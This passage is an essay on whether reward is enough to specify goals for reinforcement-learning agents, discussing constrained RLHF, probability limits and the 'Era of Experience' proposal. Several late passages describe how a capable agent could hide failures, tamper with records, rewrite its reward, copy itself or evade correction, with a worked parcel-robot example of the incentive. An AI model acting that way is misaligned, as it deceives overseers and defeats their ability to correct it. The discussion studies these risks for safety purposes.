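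Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They instead apply the limit to every prompt. Training counts only the amount by which a prompt exceeds the limit, so a prompt with a cost of −2 counts as 0 and can't offset another prompt's excess. In the example above, the average excess is then 1, and training continues to reduce it. They report better safety than earlier methods on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

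Like any limit on an average, a limit on each prompt's average cost can still hide rare harmful answers to that prompt. Setting the cost to 1 for any harmful answer and 0 for any other avoids this, because the average cost is then the probability of a harmful answer. With a threshold of 0.05, this is the same limit as in the first section, except that it applies only from starting states instead of from every state.

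In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address uncertainty about the average cost instead. They train a model under a pessimistic version of the limit, then test it on held-out data. The method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. They prove that the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is below a level the user chooses, and they tested the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

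Such a test can be demanding. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful answer, the limit is 5% and the test has 1,000 prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed rate of harm must be about 1.1% or less to give 95% confidence that the limit is met. Even then, the result is an average over prompts. To confirm a 5% limit for one particular prompt with the same confidence, a tester would need 59 answers to that prompt, none of them harmful. Doing this for 10,000 prompts would take 590,000 answers, and the results would not cover prompts outside the test.

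## Is reward enough?

Reward may be enough to produce an intelligent agent, but it isn't enough to express every goal people have for it. People debating whether "reward is enough" often confuse these two issues. A 5% limit on the probability of failure is a counterexample to the claim that a reward can express every goal, but it has almost no bearing on whether reward can produce intelligence. Much of the remaining disagreement is practical, about whether anyone will notice that a reward is wrong while they can still change it.

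### One reward, many abilities

In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), four DeepMind researchers, including Sutton, hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent that seeks reward develops these abilities because they bring it more reward. They distinguish this hypothesis from Sutton's reward hypothesis in a footnote.

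Researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling images correctly for perception or finding the equilibrium of a game for social intelligence. Silver and colleagues argue that a single goal can produce all these abilities if the environment is demanding enough. A squirrel that only wants to be less hungry still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about where they are. Most of the difficulty comes from the squirrel's environment, so many other rewards would produce similar abilities. In their most extreme example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and may end up studying tides and founding a company that collects pebbles.

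"Reward is enough" takes its main evidence from AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had set separate objectives for openings, tactics and endgames. AlphaZero learned all three together and discovered new opening sequences. This is good evidence about Go, where the rules are fixed and the winner is clear. Extending the result to the natural world is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need.

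Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. He has a point about the words "can be understood as", because Silver and colleagues accept that any behaviour can in principle be induced by some specially chosen reward, so almost any ability can be "understood" in this way after the fact. But they also predict that abilities will appear under simple rewards not designed to produce them, which experiments can test.

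### The case for several signals

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*, published in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in 2022. They agree that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even some forms of language, but object that an intelligent agent has to balance conflicting objectives and that one number represents them poorly.

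Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some of the best compromises, those in a concave part of the trade-off curve. For example, the parcel robot's medium route is never the best choice, whatever the penalty for failure. This argument holds if the robot must commit to one route. If it may randomise, the curve has no concave parts, and every efficient policy is best under some weighting. The problem from the earlier proof remains, because the weighting that makes the coin toss optimal also makes the fast route optimal.

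Their point about flexibility is stronger, because it holds even when a single reward could express the goal. With a penalty of 40 for each failure, the fast and slow routes both have an expected reward of 6. A robot that has learned only these totals can't tell which route is dangerous, so it has to start learning again if the site manager tightens the limit to 3%. A robot that has learned the task reward and the failure probability separately can immediately work out that it should take the fast route in 30% of runs and the slow route in the rest, for an average task reward of 7.2.

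*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) makes a related point about software. A failed test shows that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague can explain what rule to follow instead. Turning all three into one number loses most of that information. Silver and colleagues' answer was that an agent can learn from its observations as well as its rewards. For example, a robot with a camera can count its own falls. The objection is therefore strongest against agents that learn only the value of each action, and weaker against agents that also build a model of their surroundings.

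Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising reward, and expect a general solution to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. Formally, they are right, because every MDP is a constrained MDP with no constraints, but not the other way round. However, a list of rewards doesn't determine what the agent should do. The agent also needs a rule for choosing, and with a 5% limit, the part of that rule that a reward can't express is the threshold.

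### What animals show

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but the animals it produces have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and the need for company. Regulating salt intake alone involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and sensors that detect how concentrated the blood is. Biologists also haven't found a single chemical that acts as a universal reward. Dopamine, the usual candidate, seems to signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got.

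The evidence from animals against a single scalar reward is weaker than it looks. Vamplew and colleagues note that some brain regions may value food and drink on a common scale, but that their relative value changes with hunger and thirst. A scalar reward can change in the same way if the state includes how hungry and thirsty the animal is. They also argue that pain and hunger can't share a reward because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. But a reward can express urgency by giving a large penalty for each minute an injury goes untreated. Pitis's theorem would rule out a single Markov reward only if the animal discounted pain and hunger at different rates, and a difference in urgency doesn't show that it does.

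Evolution may even support the other side, since a process with one objective has produced creatures with many. Vamplew and colleagues consider this reply and answer that a designer who already knows which signals matter should supply them instead of waiting for the agent to develop them. That is sensible engineering advice, but it doesn't refute a hypothesis about where intelligence comes from.

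### The pebble collector as a warning

Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector as a success. Vamplew and colleagues think it resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They find it worrying that a paper calling for general artificial intelligence doesn't mention safety or suggest which reward such a system should have.

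They propose a cycle of review and adjustment. The agent first learns good policies for many trade-offs between its objectives. An overseer selects one, watches the results, and then chooses a different trade-off, orders more training or adds an overlooked objective. Because the objectives stay separate, the agent can report which trade-off led to a bad decision. It can also stop and ask when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

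Separate objectives make a trade-off visible, but they don't ensure that each signal measures the right thing. A robot with a separate penalty for recorded falls can still score well by damaging the recorder. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers, and claim only that having several objectives would make it more transparent than having a single one.

### What the 5% limit refutes

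Sutton's hypothesis, on its strong reading, covers every goal, so one counterexample refutes it. The probability limit is a counterexample, at least if the robot's states and actions stay as they are. The reward-is-enough hypothesis requires only that some rewards produce intelligence. To refute it, a critic would need an ability that no reward could produce, and keeping to a 5% limit is a goal rather than an ability. A robot that always takes the fast route may still be a superb driver. Silver and colleagues suggest that the intelligence an agent acquires may have little to do with the goal it was given.

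The proof does count against one of the supporting arguments in "Reward is enough", which lists risk-sensitive objectives among the special cases that a general solution would cover. In the paper's framework, a reward may depend on the whole history, so it can express some kinds of caution, but it still can't express a limit on the share of runs that fail.

A defender could reply that the limit belongs in the environment instead of the reward. Suppose the site manager withdraws the parcel robot's permit if it fails more than five times in 100 deliveries, and losing the permit reduces its total reward by more than 40 units. The best policy is to take the fast route until the fifth failure and the slow route for the remaining deliveries. The robot never fails a sixth time, and its average reward is 7.99 per delivery, almost as much as with the coin toss. An ordinary reward-maximiser has learned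 to respect a limit, much as a company obeys a regulator to avoid losing its licence.

I would not call this an encoding of the original specification, though.

The rule limits the number of failures in each hundred deliveries, and until the fifth failure every delivery carries a 10% risk. The limit is also still written in the permit, and the robot now has a reason to hide its sixth failure.

### Prices and limits

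The defenders' best argument on principle is that a coherent goal assigns a fixed penalty to each failure instead of capping the probability of failure. Under a 5% limit, the difference between 4.9% and 5.1%, one failure in 500 runs, decides whether a policy is acceptable, while reducing the risk from 4.9% to zero has no effect on acceptability. A fixed penalty treats every failure alike and satisfies the independence axiom, which a limit violates.

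Critics can answer that regulators and engineers still write limits, and for good reasons. An inspector can check a failure rate without knowing what a delivery is worth. Regulators can use prices to decide where a limit should be. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values preventing a death at more than $10 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of a rule. But the resulting rule usually gives manufacturers a requirement to meet rather than a price.

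A badly set penalty can also go unnoticed. With a penalty of 50, the parcel robot earns 6 per delivery at its original site. At the site where it fails in 6% of runs under the same penalty, it earns $10 - 0.06 \times 50 = 7$. Anyone who watches only the total reward sees an improvement, even though about 600 in 10,000 deliveries fail and the limit allows 500. The designer can count failures separately, but then the reward is no longer the only statement of the goal.

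Szepesvári takes a position between the two camps. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, he observes that people usually find it easiest to specify a problem by giving several objectives, such as slowing the spread of a virus while keeping the economy going. He finds the reward hypothesis limiting for problems with constraints, but for these he recommends a method that keeps adjusting the weights on the rewards and still uses techniques built for a single reward. He takes this as support for studying simple problems thoroughly before complicated ones, although he had not seen a complete analysis of the method.

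This defends the first reading of Sutton's hypothesis, as advice on research strategy, but abandons the second. It is also consistent with the result by Zahavy and colleagues, in which a second player keeps changing the reward.

### The third dogma

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues name the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that shape the field. The other two are a focus on environments at the expense of agents, and the idea that learning ends when the agent finds a solution. They want researchers to drop those two entirely, but ask only for "a nuanced approach" to the reward hypothesis. They say it doesn't deserve to be called a dogma, since it led to much of the field's success.

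Their main worry is the completeness axiom, because some values may not be comparable at all. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be "greater" than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. A safety limit is appealing partly because an engineer can write "at most 5%" without deciding how many parcels a fall is worth. But the limit still involves some comparison, because it gives a fall no weight at all below 5%.

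The independence axiom matters more for a probability limit. Abel and colleagues mention the Allais paradox, a case in which people violate it. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

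Abel and colleagues ask researchers to know what they give up by writing a reward function, and to consider alternatives, including constraints, measures of risk and logical goals. They don't conclude that rewards are useless.

Abel and Ho returned to the subject in 2026 with *The syntax and semantics of goals*, which compares a reward to the wording of a sentence and a preference to its meaning. They also emphasise that people combine goals easily, for example by turning "run the Boston Marathon" and "avoid injury" into "run the Boston Marathon without getting injured".

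A manager can add the limit "fail in at most 5% of runs" to any job, but the size of the penalty needed depends on the task's rewards. If the parcel robot's fast route earned 12 instead of 10, the penalty needed to deter the robot from taking it would rise from 40 to 60, even though the safety requirement had not changed.

### Rewards that users can revise

Silver and Sutton took up the problem of steering such agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). The chapter doesn't cite Vamplew and colleagues, but it comes closest to answering them. Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems are running out of useful human data and will have to learn mainly from their own experience. They also concede that, on the surface, pursuing a single signal doesn't appear to produce an AI that people can reliably steer towards whatever they want.

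Silver and Sutton propose a reward that adapts to the user. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then adjusts the network. This creates two levels of optimisation, in which the agent maximises the current reward and the system changes that reward to improve the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward before it did too much damage. In their example, an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward once people showed concern. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

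The proposal resembles the review cycle of Vamplew and colleagues, except that the agent still receives one number. Whether it could enforce a 5% limit depends on what the feedback is about. If customers rate each delivery separately and the system maximises the average rating, the top level is an expected reward, and the earlier proof applies. If the site manager looks at the failure rate over many deliveries and complains only when it exceeds 5%, the system can work like the adjustable penalty described earlier. But with that penalty, the robot changed its route only after about 80 failures. This may be acceptable for dropped parcels, but not for an accident that must not happen even once.

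In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn by reinforcement, but expects this plan for controlling it to fail. In the fitness example, the agent could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise without end, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker.

Developers now deal with such behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for a while and then fail suddenly, because an agent that plans well enough will treat the developers' intervention as another obstacle. It may hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

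The parcel robot shows where the incentive comes from. With a penalty of 20, the fast route is worth 8 and the slow route 6. Suppose the manager would raise the penalty to 50 on learning the true number of failures. The robot would then switch to the slow route and lose 2 per delivery as measured by its current reward, so it gains by concealing its falls. This robot is presumably too simple to work that out, but a more capable agent might. An explicit limit wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent with a limit on recorded failures has the same reason to tamper with the record.

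Byrnes also argues that correcting the reward may not correct the agent. Many learning agents choose plans using value estimates learned from past rewards, and these estimates can be wrong in new situations. If such an agent copies itself elsewhere or rewrites its own reward, correcting the reward afterwards is too late.

Marklund and colleagues' work on fixed rewards makes the timing of corrections more important. Silver and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that many different rewards can produce a capable agent. In Marklund and colleagues' model, this is also the danger, because an agent can be highly capable while its reward contains too little information about what people want. An incompetent agent is comparatively safe, since a coding agent that made random changes to an energy grid's software would struggle to get any of them accepted. The model covers only fixed rewards, so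 it doesn't contradict Silver and Sutton, but it suggests that revisions to the reward have to arrive before the agent becomes too capable.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* supports learning from experience but finds the two-level proposal incomplete. Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which signal should take priority when two conflict. The second question is central to a safety specification, because somebody still has to decide how the reward should weigh a faster delivery against a greater chance of a fall. Misleading feedback could also make a poor reward worse, and an agent that adapts to people's reactions might learn to recognise when they are watching.

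These questions may soon have practical answers. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company whose first funding round was reportedly about a billion dollars.
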